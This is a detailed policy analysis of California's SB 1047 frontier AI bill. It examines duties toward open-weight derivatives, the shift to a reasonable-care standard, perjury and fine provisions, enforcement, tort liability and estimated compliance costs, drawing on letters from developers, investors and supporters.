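Outdated descriptions of the shutdown duty continued to appear after the bill was amended. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and institutions that promotes open AI development, as objecting that the duty applied to models of 10^26 operations "or similar performance". The article appeared on 19 August, more than ten weeks after Wiener removed the similar-performance test.

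### Answering for strangers' copies

Even after the shutdown amendments, a developer kept some responsibility for copies it had given away, because the enrolled bill limited only some duties to derivatives the developer controlled.

| Duty in the enrolled bill | Derivatives it applied to |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Those the developer controlled |
| Full shutdown | Those the developer controlled |
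| Reporting safety incidents | Those the developer controlled |
| Testing for unreasonable risk | All |
| Reasonable care over safeguards | All |
| Reasonable care to make actions traceable | All |
| No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |

Safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written in late July, used Meta as an example. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but it probably can't stop someone from downloading one and fine-tuning the refusals away. If Meta also had to vouch for the altered copy, the article argued, the only way to comply might be to withhold the model.

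In June, the Assembly committee's staff also doubted that an original developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," they wrote. The word "guarantee" was too strong, since the June text asked only for "reasonable assurance". The fraction also applied only to a model near the 10^26-operation line. For one trained with 10^27 operations, the same fine-tuning threshold would be 3% of the original compute. The difficulty remains, however, because stripping out safeguards takes far less compute than the threshold.

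The Frontier Model Division could not have lowered the threshold until 2027, so this power would not have helped a developer planning an earlier release.

A week before the August amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made the most careful version of the open-source case in a letter to Wiener. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing them. They objected that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it did not mean. They also objected to requiring developers to identify in advance which tests and results would be enough to give that assurance, especially for derivatives. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.

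The comparison is a little unfair to the bill, which was concerned with mass casualties and damage of $500 million, not crimes on the scale of a ransom note. But their point about tests was strong. A developer can test only the modifications it thinks of, not everything that strangers will later do to the model.

### What "reasonable care" changed

The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The old wording required a developer's safety plan to provide assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk. After the change, the duty concerned the developer's conduct, so a developer that had tested sensibly and acted on what it found could satisfy it even if something later went wrong. Calvin said the change recognised that models behave unexpectedly and that developers can't foresee every harm.

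The enrolled bill listed four factors for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other protocols could have put a company that published its model's weights at a disadvantage, because competitors with closed models could monitor users and withdraw access.

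Developers also no longer had to name specific tests before training. Instead, they had to describe a testing procedure before training and record the actual tests before release. This change addressed much of the objection from Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face.

The final text also narrowed the harms covered. A developer was responsible only for critical harms that its creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or "materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed.

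Suppose that Meta publishes a covered model, and a criminal group removes its refusals for a few hundred dollars and uses it to attack a power grid. If Meta had tested the model without its refusals and found that it added little to what attackers could already do, Meta would have had a good defence under the bill, even if the tests turned out to be wrong. If the tests had shown that this version could plan the attack, Meta would have had trouble calling the release reasonable, because refusals that anyone could remove cheaply would have done little to help its defence.

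In practice, a developer could have published a covered model if it was acceptably safe without its built-in safeguards. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a question-and-answer page by the bill's backers, described this more favorably, saying that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. The bill probably would have prevented the open release of models that had those capabilities.

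A developer in Meta's position would still have faced several risks. A company that publishes its weights can't take them back, so it has to make the right decision the first time. It also couldn't have used the licence to pass liability on to users, because the enrolled bill voided contract terms that did so. "Unreasonable risk" was also a matter of judgement. Understanding AI asked whether Meta could defend a model that had helped in a cyberattack by showing that it had prevented many others. The bill did not answer this directly. The backers' summary defined an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives lawyers little guidance.

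Read literally, the $10 million floor also excluded cheaply fine-tuned copies from the definition of a derivative, so the original developer would have had no duty towards the copies that worried people most. The drafters probably did not intend this. Zvi instead wrote in his guide to the bill that the original developer remained responsible for models that others fine-tuned below the threshold. The bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A court would probably have agreed with Zvi, but the drafting mistake gave developers an argument they had not had in July.

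### The models small projects build on

If a large company's lawyers had decided that publishing a covered model was too risky, startups and academics would have had to use a weaker open model or pay for access to a closed one.

At a Y Combinator event in July, Andrew Ng said he would have "a hard time knowing what exactly I would need to do to comply", Understanding AI reported. He added that such laws could affect whether startups were able to keep innovating. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, put more weight on open collaboration. In an essay for Fortune in early August, she argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if somebody might later shut it down, and that academic research would suffer because it depends on open models. By then, on the better reading of the text, the shutdown duty no longer covered downloaded copies. Her concern for academics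 did not depend on that duty, since they would have been just as badly off if a company never published its model.

The AI Alliance predicted, in a statement on the possible veto, that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them rely more on proprietary ones. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* went further, claiming that even using large open-source models in California would be hard because the bill required developers to prevent downstream modifications. The bill did not require this. Developers would have had to guard against unsafe modifications to the copies they controlled and consider the risks from other copies, but people who downloaded a model would have remained free to use and change it.

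Supporters often did not address the concern that open-source projects would lose access to future open models. After the bill passed, LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reported that open-source developers feared liability for software they gave away without seeking a profit. Wiener replied that the bill was aimed at huge foundation models. That was a good answer for non-profits worried about their own liability, since they were very unlikely to spend enough to have any developer duties, but it did not address the worry about losing the next Llama.

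Zvi addressed that loss when he told Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." His view makes sense if the models could help to kill large numbers of people. Dan Hendrycks, who led the bill's most important sponsor, thought there was an 80% chance that powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence in the coming years. People who share that estimate will see a withheld model as a benefit of the law, while those who think large models are about as dangerous as trucks, which people also occasionally turn into bombs, will see it as a loss.

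### Would Meta have withheld a model?

Meta's Rob Sherman objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, said the company was particularly worried about open-source innovation. In the remarks quoted, neither man said that Meta would withhold a model. Meta declined to discuss the August amendments, which changed the standard it would have had to meet.

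The best evidence that companies might not release models in California came from Europe. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that this risk was "not entirely speculative". In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she pointed out that Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe. Andreessen Horowitz cited the same decision and Apple's plans to hold back AI features there.

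Apple's case is weak evidence, since it concerned features on Apple's own devices and a European competition law. Meta's is better, because it shows that Meta would withhold an open model from a large market over regulation. But Meta could leave out Europe and still publish everywhere else. According to Wiener, SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, so Meta could not have avoided the bill by blocking downloads from the state. It would have had to publish the model under the bill's rules or keep it from everyone, and its decision in Europe is little evidence of which it would have chosen.

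Meta also had commercial reasons to keep publishing open models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July that the company had saved billions of dollars by releasing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. He expected open models to bring benefits too. Any legal risk would have had to outweigh those benefits for Meta to stop publishing.

The bill would not have covered any existing model. Meta put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold. At the growth rate that Andreessen Horowitz cited, a successor a year later would have been covered. A startup without access to that successor could still have used Llama 3.1, so it would have either missed the successor's improvements or paid for a closed model instead.

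Understanding AI described two cases in which the loss would never occur. Training might become so efficient that companies could build leading models for less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover those models. Or training might become so expensive that even Meta could not afford to give its models away. The bill would have mattered to small projects if costs ended up in between, which Understanding AI called quite likely. The market could then have split into strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones. This forecast was reasonable, but neither side estimated how likely Meta was to withhold a model or what that would have cost the people who wanted it.

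### Protections and CalCompute

Wiener told his critics in July that the bill supported open source in other ways. He cited a new advisory council to "advocate for and support" safe open-source development, a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that the Division seek that community's views.

The June text gave the advisory committee a smaller role than his description suggested. The committee would have written evaluation guidelines for open models that could not cause critical harm, advised the legislature on incentives such as tax credits for open models that were not covered, and commented on future policy. It could not have exempted covered models from the bill's requirements. Andreessen Horowitz feared that courts would use the guidelines against open-source developers. That was far-fetched, since the guidelines were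 for models that could not cause critical harm, but the firm was right that the committee offered no legal protection. The enrolled bill dropped the committee but kept the board seat, as one of nine instead of one of five. It also still required the state to consider the open-source community's views when setting compute thresholds and rules for auditors.

Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the August amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers. That is a fair description of the advisory bodies, but it understates the change to a reasonable care standard and the minimum spending threshold for fine-tuning, both of which had legal force.

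CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, was the more valuable offer, at least on paper. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face applauded it in their otherwise critical letter. The backers' question-and-answer page described the bill as creating the cluster, but the enrolled bill would have created a 14-member consortium to design one, preferably at the University of California. The consortium would have reported to the legislature by 1 January 2026 on what the cluster would cost, who should pay and who could use it. The bill did not guarantee any compute, and even the consortium depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

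A modest cluster could have helped academics run experiments and fine-tune existing models. Replacing a withheld model would have been much harder. At $2 a chip-hour, the compute to train one model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have cost the state about $53 million, and the compute for any model the bill covered would have cost at least $100 million, excluding staff pay.

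## Could developers have gone to prison or faced ruinous penalties?

No version of SB 1047 would have sent a developer to prison for failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model. But until August 2024, the bill's text meant that an executive who knowingly lied in a safety certificate could have committed perjury, a felony that carries two to four years in prison in California. The bill's fines were small relative to the budgets of large laboratories, but they could have seriously harmed a startup that had spent most of its money on one model. After a catastrophe, damages would have been a bigger threat than fines to any company, and victims could already sue for damages without the bill.

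### What executives would have certified

The perjury penalty applied to certificates that developers had to send to the Frontier Model Division. In early April, CalChamber objected to the one certifying that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, because it thought developers could not in practice be as certain as the bill required. The 20 June amendments removed that certificate.

Developers still had to certify compliance every year. The June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed with its analysis, required a senior executive to sign "a certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". The certificate had to specify the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and assess "the risk that compliance with the safety and security protocol may be insufficient" to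 prevent them. The 3 July version kept the perjury penalty, according to the bill's official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

Y Combinator warned that because of the bill's perjury penalty, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In his 1 July letter, Wiener called this claim categorically false. He wrote that perjury requires a knowing lie, so good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model would not count.

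He was right about Y Combinator's claim. Under California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true a material matter "which he or she knows to be false". An executive who honestly believed a false statement would not have committed perjury. "Willfully" means that the person made the statement on purpose, whether or not they wanted to hurt anyone or gain anything by it.

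### Swearing to a forecast

Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that the legal standard was willfulness, not intent, and defined willfulness as being willing to commit the act while knowing the facts. That is a fair definition of the general term, but it doesn't support Y Combinator's claim, because someone who fails to anticipate a misuse doesn't know about it.

The firm's better argument was about uncertainty. Executives would have had to decide which risks to list and how serious to call them, and the firm feared that they could be charged for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". That fear was overstated, because the clause covered only harms that the model might "reasonably" cause, and leaving out an unlikely one would normally be a judgement, not a knowing falsehood.

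But the Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. An executive who certified without qualification that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, knowing that nobody had tested it for this, would have taken a real legal risk. An executive who described the company's tests and wrote that they had found no such ability would have been safe, even if the tests had missed something.

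Certifying compliance was harder than describing risks, because the June text still required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. An executive who thought the company's tests were good enough could have signed honestly, even if a court later disagreed. One who privately doubted the tests but signed without qualification would have faced more legal risk, though a prosecutor would have struggled to prove what the executive believed. Wiener's claim that only intentional liars had anything to fear was therefore nearly right, but it slightly understated the risk to executives who signed statements they had not checked.

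Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". This was accurate, and the official digest described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". Wiener also called the firm's statement misleading, but his main complaint was that it implied startups were covered.

Andreessen Horowitz added that, to its knowledge, software developers had never had to certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before selling it. The 5 June text, which LegiPlex reproduces, had required such a certificate before training from developers that claimed an exemption. But the objection was out of date by August, because the 20 June text gave developers until 30 days after a model's release to send the first certificate.

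The firm also predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful. It cited accounting research that linked disclosure beyond a certain point to worse decisions by financial analysts. The prediction is plausible, since adding a risk takes almost no effort and omitting one might lead to an investigation. The research is weaker support for it, because analysts read filings from many companies, while the state would have received certificates from only a few developers.

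The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, the Los Angeles Times reported. Executives would still have had to sign a yearly statement, now addressed to the Attorney General. A small wording change also helped them, because the June text had required them to give the nature and magnitude of possible harms, while the final text required "an assessment of" the nature and magnitude.

Supporters described the change as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones, but the main fine in the final bill applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk. A false statement that did neither would not have triggered the fine, though the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the company to correct the statement.

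### Ten per cent, then thirty

From June onwards, every version of the bill let the Attorney General ask a court to fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for each later one. Before 5 June, the percentages applied to the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The new calculation left out expenses such as data purchases and used average cloud prices instead of the developer's own accounts. Zvi approved because it prevented "Hollywood accounting", the film studio practice of making successful films appear to lose money. The Assembly committee's June summary still described the old calculation.

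For a model with $150 million of training compute, the maximum penalty was $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. A newly trained model was covered only if its training compute cost more than $100 million, so the maximums would always have been above $10 million and $30 million. The maximum was less clear for a model that became covered through fine-tuning. If someone spent $12 million fine-tuning a covered model, the maximum for a first violation would have been $1.2 million if only the fine-tuning counted, but the text did not settle whether the original training counted too.

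The bill did not limit a developer's total fines. If a court found four separate violations involving the $150 million model, the maximum would have been $15 million plus three times $45 million, or $150 million, which equals the cost of the training compute. A court might have treated several failures in one safety plan as a single violation, but the California Legislature did not specify this. The bill did cap fines for related violations by auditors and companies that run computing clusters. Their fines started at $50,000, rose to $100,000 for later violations and could not exceed $10 million for a group of related ones.

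A fine would have hurt some companies more than others. Andreessen Horowitz's letter cited a news report that OpenAI might lose $5 billion in 2024, and a $15 million fine would have equaled 0.3% of that loss. A startup that had raised $200 million and spent $150 million of it on compute would have had $50 million left. It could have survived a $15 million fine, but a later fine of $45 million would have exceeded its remaining $35 million. It also couldn't have avoided the fines by putting the model in a subsidiary with no money, because the bill required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid paying.

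These are maximums, and a company estimating its costs would also have to consider how likely it was to pay them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer of the $150 million model has a 2% chance each year of committing a first violation that qualifies for a fine. The Attorney General then has a 50% chance of suing and winning, and the court imposes half the maximum, or $7.5 million. The expected fine is 0.02 × 0.5 × $7.5 million, or $75,000 a year. If the violation were ten times as likely, the expected fine would be $750,000 a year, or 0.5% of the model's compute cost.

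A small company might reasonably worry more than this average suggests, because it can't spread one large fine over many years or models. Its investors would also have had no past cases to estimate the probabilities from. That is a reason to add a margin for uncertainty, but not to treat the $15 million as an ordinary cost of training a model.

### Enforcement before a catastrophe

On 1 July, Wiener assured his critics that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill did not support this.

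The 20 June amendments postponed changes to the enforcement rules, so the rules in print when he wrote appear to have been those of 5 June. Under that text, the Attorney General could sue any developer violating the act. A court could issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, if there was an imminent risk to public safety. It could also impose the 10% fine for a violation in 2026 or later, even without any harm or imminent risk.

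| Remedy | 5 June text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of up to 10%, then 30% | Any violation from 2026 | Violations from 2026 that cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent risk to public safety |
| Injunction | Only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or at an imminent risk to public safety | Any violation |
| Damages | For people harmed by violations from 1 July 2025 | No starting date given |

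The August amendments brought the rules on fines closer to Wiener's description. Calvin said they responded to worries about premature enforcement. Earlier versions had allowed lawsuits over poor security practices before anything had gone wrong, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a law firm summary, described civil penalties as available only after actual harm or under an imminent threat to public safety.

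That was accurate for the main fine on developers, but it could mislead readers about enforcement as a whole. The enrolled bill dropped the earlier condition on injunctions, so a court could have ordered a developer to run a missing safety test before anyone was hurt. Fines on cluster operators and auditors did not depend on harm either.

Suppose that in 2026 a developer released the $150 million model without the required tests, and it caused no harm. Under the June text, the developer would have risked a $15 million fine, but not an injunction unless the model posed an imminent risk. Under the final text, it would have risked an injunction but no fine. Most companies would have been better off under the final text, since they could avoid further trouble by doing the tests. A company whose product launch depended on the model might have preferred the fine, because an injunction could delay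 the launch for months.

The duties in the final bill were about preventing critical harms, but even under that version a developer could be fined for a breach that led to a much smaller harm, such as an injury to one person or damage to property of any value. If thieves copied a model's weights because the developer had neglected security, the theft itself might have been enough for a fine.

Wiener's version would also have been a weaker safety law. A $15 million fine adds little deterrence when the damage is $500 million, and a company bankrupted by the damage may pay nothing. Enforcing the law before harm occurs is most useful for accidents of that size, although it also exposes companies to lawsuits over failures that might never have hurt anyone.

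### What victims could already sue for

Wiener argued that the bill's critics had overlooked existing law. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model cost to train, while SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue over a few very large models. He concluded that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller" than the liability developers already faced.

The legal basis for such a suit is negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), cites the section of California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A victim generally has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused a loss.

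Each step could be difficult after an AI catastrophe. If a criminal group used a model to attack a power grid, the developer could argue that it owed no duty to strangers or that the criminals alone were responsible. Courts also had little guidance on what a careful AI developer does. Wiener was right that developers already faced lawsuits, but he did not show that victims would often win them.

Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most software use. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California case on a rule that bars some negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have a contract. That rule protects a developer whose customer loses money because a model gives bad advice. It would not help much against a lawsuit by the family of someone killed in an attack, because the family never signed a contract and its loss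 is not purely financial.

The firm also pointed out that federal law already bans bioweapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. Those laws cover the attacker but do little about a developer who carelessly released a dangerous model, the conduct SB 1047 would have regulated.

Andreessen Horowitz was right on the narrower point that the bill would have added liability. The bill allowed fines payable to the state and injunctions over missing tests, which go beyond what a negligence suit offers. The California Legislature also made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those in other laws and preserved existing remedies, so a developer could have followed every rule in the bill and still lost a negligence case. Companies would have faced both the existing liability and the new one, so it would not have mattered much to them whether the new one was smaller.

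The bill also let the Attorney General recover damages, including punitive damages, which California allows only in cases of oppression, fraud or malice. The June text had specified damages for "persons aggrieved", but the enrolled bill did not identify who would receive the money. A court would presumably have stopped the state and the victims from both collecting for the same loss, though the bill did not specify how.

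### A benchmark for juries

SB 1047 could also have changed the outcome of private lawsuits, even though it gave victims no new right to sue. The final bill required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, including some harms from copies that other people had modified. A victim's lawyer could have cited this requirement if a developer argued that it owed no duty of care to people it had no dealings with.

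The bill would also have let a victim's lawyer use the published protocols and audit reports as evidence, along with a comparison to competitors' protocols, which the bill made relevant to reasonable care. This comparison predated the August amendments. The June text required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions based on it, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore.

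Under California's Evidence Code, a court can presume that someone was negligent if they broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. This presumption would have added little to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, because a victim would already have had to prove a lack of care to show that the developer had broken that duty. It could have mattered more for specific duties, such as recording tests or arranging a yearly audit, if the victim could connect the breach to the injury.

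The same benchmark could have protected careful companies. A developer with a better protocol than its competitors could have shown a jury the protocol and records of having followed it. Without the bill, it would first have had to convince the jury what good practice was, in an industry with few settled standards. The clearer standard would have raised expected damages for developers that were less careful than their competitors and might have lowered them for the rest.

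This effect could have been larger than the fines. If a catastrophe caused $500 million of damage and the benchmark raised the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 50%, the developer's expected damages would rise by $50 million. That is more than three times the maximum fine for a first violation involving the $150 million model. If the chance of such a catastrophe were one in a thousand each year, the expected increase would be $50,000 a year. If the benchmark helped the developer instead, its expected damages would fall.

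## What would compliance have cost a covered developer?

Opponents of SB 1047 called it expensive and supporters called it cheap, but the public debate produced almost no estimates of what a developer would have spent to comply. Letters about the bill from Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz gave no estimate, and neither did the backers' question-and-answer page. Zvi, who supported the bill, did give two figures in his guide to the August text, both for the yearly audit, which was only one of the duties.

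### The price of an audit

Zvi ran a question about audit costs on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Traders gave an 81% chance that a developer could get an audit for less than $500,000 if the bill became law. Zvi thought the real chance was higher. He also thought it highly unlikely that audits would cost more than 1% of what a developer had spent on compute to train the model.

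These are weak estimates, as Zvi partly admitted. He wrote that auditing was not his area of expertise, and he called the market "very lightly traded", so its price reflected a few people's views. The traders were also betting on whether anyone would sell an audit below a certain price, but a large laboratory might have paid more for a thorough one, and its staff would have spent time gathering documents and answering the auditor's questions.

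The 1% figure is roughly consistent with the $500,000 one. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, a $500,000 annual audit equals 0.5% of the training compute cost each year, or 1% over two years and 1.5% over three. Zvi's limit holds if audits cost somewhat less than $500,000, as he expected, or if one audit covers several models. The bill's enrolled text seems to allow a shared audit, because it required each developer to have its compliance checked every year but did not require a separate audit of each model.

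No auditor could have quoted a firm price in 2024 because the Government Operations Agency still had to write the rules for audits. According to the bill's digest, the agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue them, a year after audits became mandatory. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the industry also lacked standard measures of AI safety, which would make the work harder for auditors and developers.

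### What opponents claimed

In an August letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its co-signers warned of "burdensome compliance costs" but gave no figure. That month CalChamber also circulated an economic study by Encina Advisors, but its figures for jobs, wages and taxes describe the size of the industry, not what a developer would spend to comply.

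Some critics objected to the number of laws a developer would face. In May, a coalition that included SIIA (2024), a software trade group, told legislators that the 30 April text would add confusion to already fragmented American AI rules. A company under several laws has to pay lawyers to reconcile them. Zvi expected this cost to be small because states that copied SB 1047 would require mostly the same work. He was probably right about close copies, but a state that wrote its own definitions and deadlines would have created new work.

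Other opponents described duties that no developer could have met. In a June coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), the signatories wrote that developers would have to guarantee, before training a model, that nobody could misuse it. The bill required reasonable assurance, and later reasonable care, so any cost estimate based on a guarantee would have been far too high.

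Andreessen Horowitz was more specific about the costs in its August letter to Wiener, which listed cybersecurity, detailed testing procedures, yearly reviews and the outside auditor. The firm predicted that startups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers for work that large companies could give to their in-house lawyers. This is a good argument about the few startups that might have trained a covered model, since legal fees do not shrink in proportion to a company's budget. But the letter addressed the July text, and some of the legal work the firm had in mind came from the perjury penalty, which the legislature removed later in August.

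The firm also feared that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through a public records request. Such a disclosure could have cost a developer more than writing the documents. The enrolled bill exempted protocols and audit reports from the state's public records law and let developers remove trade secrets from the published copies.

### The large developers' letters

Anthropic had the most relevant experience because it was already following a similar policy of its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to test each new generation of models for catastrophic capabilities and to tighten safeguards when a model reaches set thresholds. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it had applied the policy to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for companies with the resources to train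 a covered model.

That judgement was about Anthropic's own policy, not SB 1047, which the company did not yet support. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic feared that if the state prescribed safety practices before anyone knew which ones worked, companies would pay for useless precautions. It thought it impractical to specify every test before a training run that might last months. It also warned that the bill's whistleblower rules could cover hundreds of thousands of contractors, including food vendors. It wanted to delete a section on uniform prices for compute and AI models.

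The August amendments removed the pricing section, let developers choose specific tests before release instead of before training, and narrowed the rules for contractors. The bill Anthropic objected to in July would therefore have cost developers more than the one Newsom received.

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August but did not call any of the bill's duties expensive. It argued that catastrophic risks were a national security matter for federal agencies, that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It also wrote that its voluntary federal commitments had "reinforced our existing practices".

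Senator Wiener's office replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols. But OpenAI did not mention the cost of tests and audits, which is some evidence that it did not expect that cost to be huge, though it may also have thought that national security would persuade a legislator more than its own expenses would.

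Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters, according to The Markup. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Meta's Rob Sherman wrote in June that it would deter innovation. The press quoted no compliance cost figure from either letter, though the full letters may have included one. The Markup did not quote Microsoft's letter. After the August amendments, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described Google, Meta and OpenAI as objecting mainly that the bill regulated how companies developed models instead of the harm people did with them.

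Sherman made one argument that bears directly on compliance cost. He wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner. Running an established test may take a few days, but inventing one can take a research team months. It is hard to say how much of that research SB 1047 would have caused, because several of Meta's competitors were already doing some of it.

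### Anthropic weighs the August text

On the same day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom the fullest account of costs and benefits from any large developer. It believed the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It thought the compliance burden was probably feasible for "companies like ours", given the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse. It expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years.

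Anthropic thought the bill's main benefit was requiring every covered developer to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies still had no protocol, it wrote, and others had been vague about theirs. Nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its protocol or its test results. Anthropic called the requirement a major improvement "with very little downside", partly because companies could decide the details of their own protocols.

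Anthropic also expected the bill to deter harm by clarifying that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and by tying their liability to the quality of their protocols. It thought the bill would advance the science of reducing AI risk, because companies would have a reason to invest in that research as well as in more capable models. Meta and Anthropic thus agreed that safety testing was immature, but Meta saw the research needed to develop the tests as an unrealistic demand, while Anthropic saw it as one of the bill's purposes.

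Anthropic worried about what the state could do before any harm had occurred. Auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the duty to take reasonable care, under rules that the Government Operations Agency had not yet written. Anthropic thought that a good auditing industry might develop if the agency wrote the rules well, but that audits might focus less on the central safety questions if it wrote them badly. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. Anthropic considered this power narrower than the earlier ones but still open to abuse.

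Anthropic's remaining complaints were about the customer checks required of cloud companies, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it considered too broad. It expected these burdens to be manageable if the state enforced the law judiciously. It wanted rules against catastrophic risk to impose only the burdens needed to prevent it, and it blamed some of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who it said had neglected this principle until very late.

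Anthropic would have had to pay these costs itself, which makes its judgement more credible than a bystander's. But the bill would have burdened it less than a competitor that had to create a safety policy from nothing. Anthropic also called the burden feasible in light of the catastrophes the law might prevent, so a company that thought those catastrophes far-fetched could have accepted Anthropic's view of the work and still opposed the bill.

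Anthropic sounded less positive about SB 1047 in 2025, when it endorsed Wiener's SB 53 and contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That description fits SB 1047's July text better than the August text, whose protocols Anthropic had described to Newsom as flexible.

### Which duties were new

The backers' page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written about a version of the bill from before August, argued that many leading developers already did similar testing and disclosure, and that their voluntary commitments to the White House called for similar actions. In July, Anthropic said that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Magic had safety frameworks that resembled the bill's protocols. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks.

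| Duty in the enrolled bill | What leading developers did or had promised | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Many already did it | Records that let outsiders repeat the tests |
| Safety and security protocol | Several had one; 16 companies had promised to publish one | Required contents and a legal duty to follow it |
| Cybersecurity | In part: frameworks called for more security as risks rose | Protection suited to the risks, including from sophisticated attackers, before training began |
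| Safeguards before release | In part: frameworks called for more safeguards as risks rose | A duty of reasonable care that extended to altered copies |
| Full shutdown | In part: a company can switch off its own servers | Written conditions for a shutdown, and the ability to carry it out promptly |
| Internal reporting by employees | In part: OpenAI had a whistleblower policy | An anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors |
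| Independent audit | New as a legal duty | One every year from 2026 |
| Statement of compliance | New | One every year, signed by a senior executive |
| Incident reports to the state | New | A 72-hour deadline |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | New in California law | Identity checks, an assessment of the customer's plans, and records kept for seven years |

Cybersecurity could have been the most expensive item in this table, because stopping well-funded, patient attackers is much harder than stopping ordinary thieves. Its cost is also the hardest to attribute to the law, because a company that has spent more than $100 million on a model already has commercial reasons to protect it from theft. The bill would have added only the cost of any security a court considered reasonable beyond what the developer wanted anyway.

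The filings would have cost less. Zvi thought a developer could easily produce the yearly statement from work it had already done. That is true of most of the contents, but the executive who signed it would also have had to describe how they verified compliance and which materials they reviewed. A careful executive would have wanted lawyers to check the statement first.

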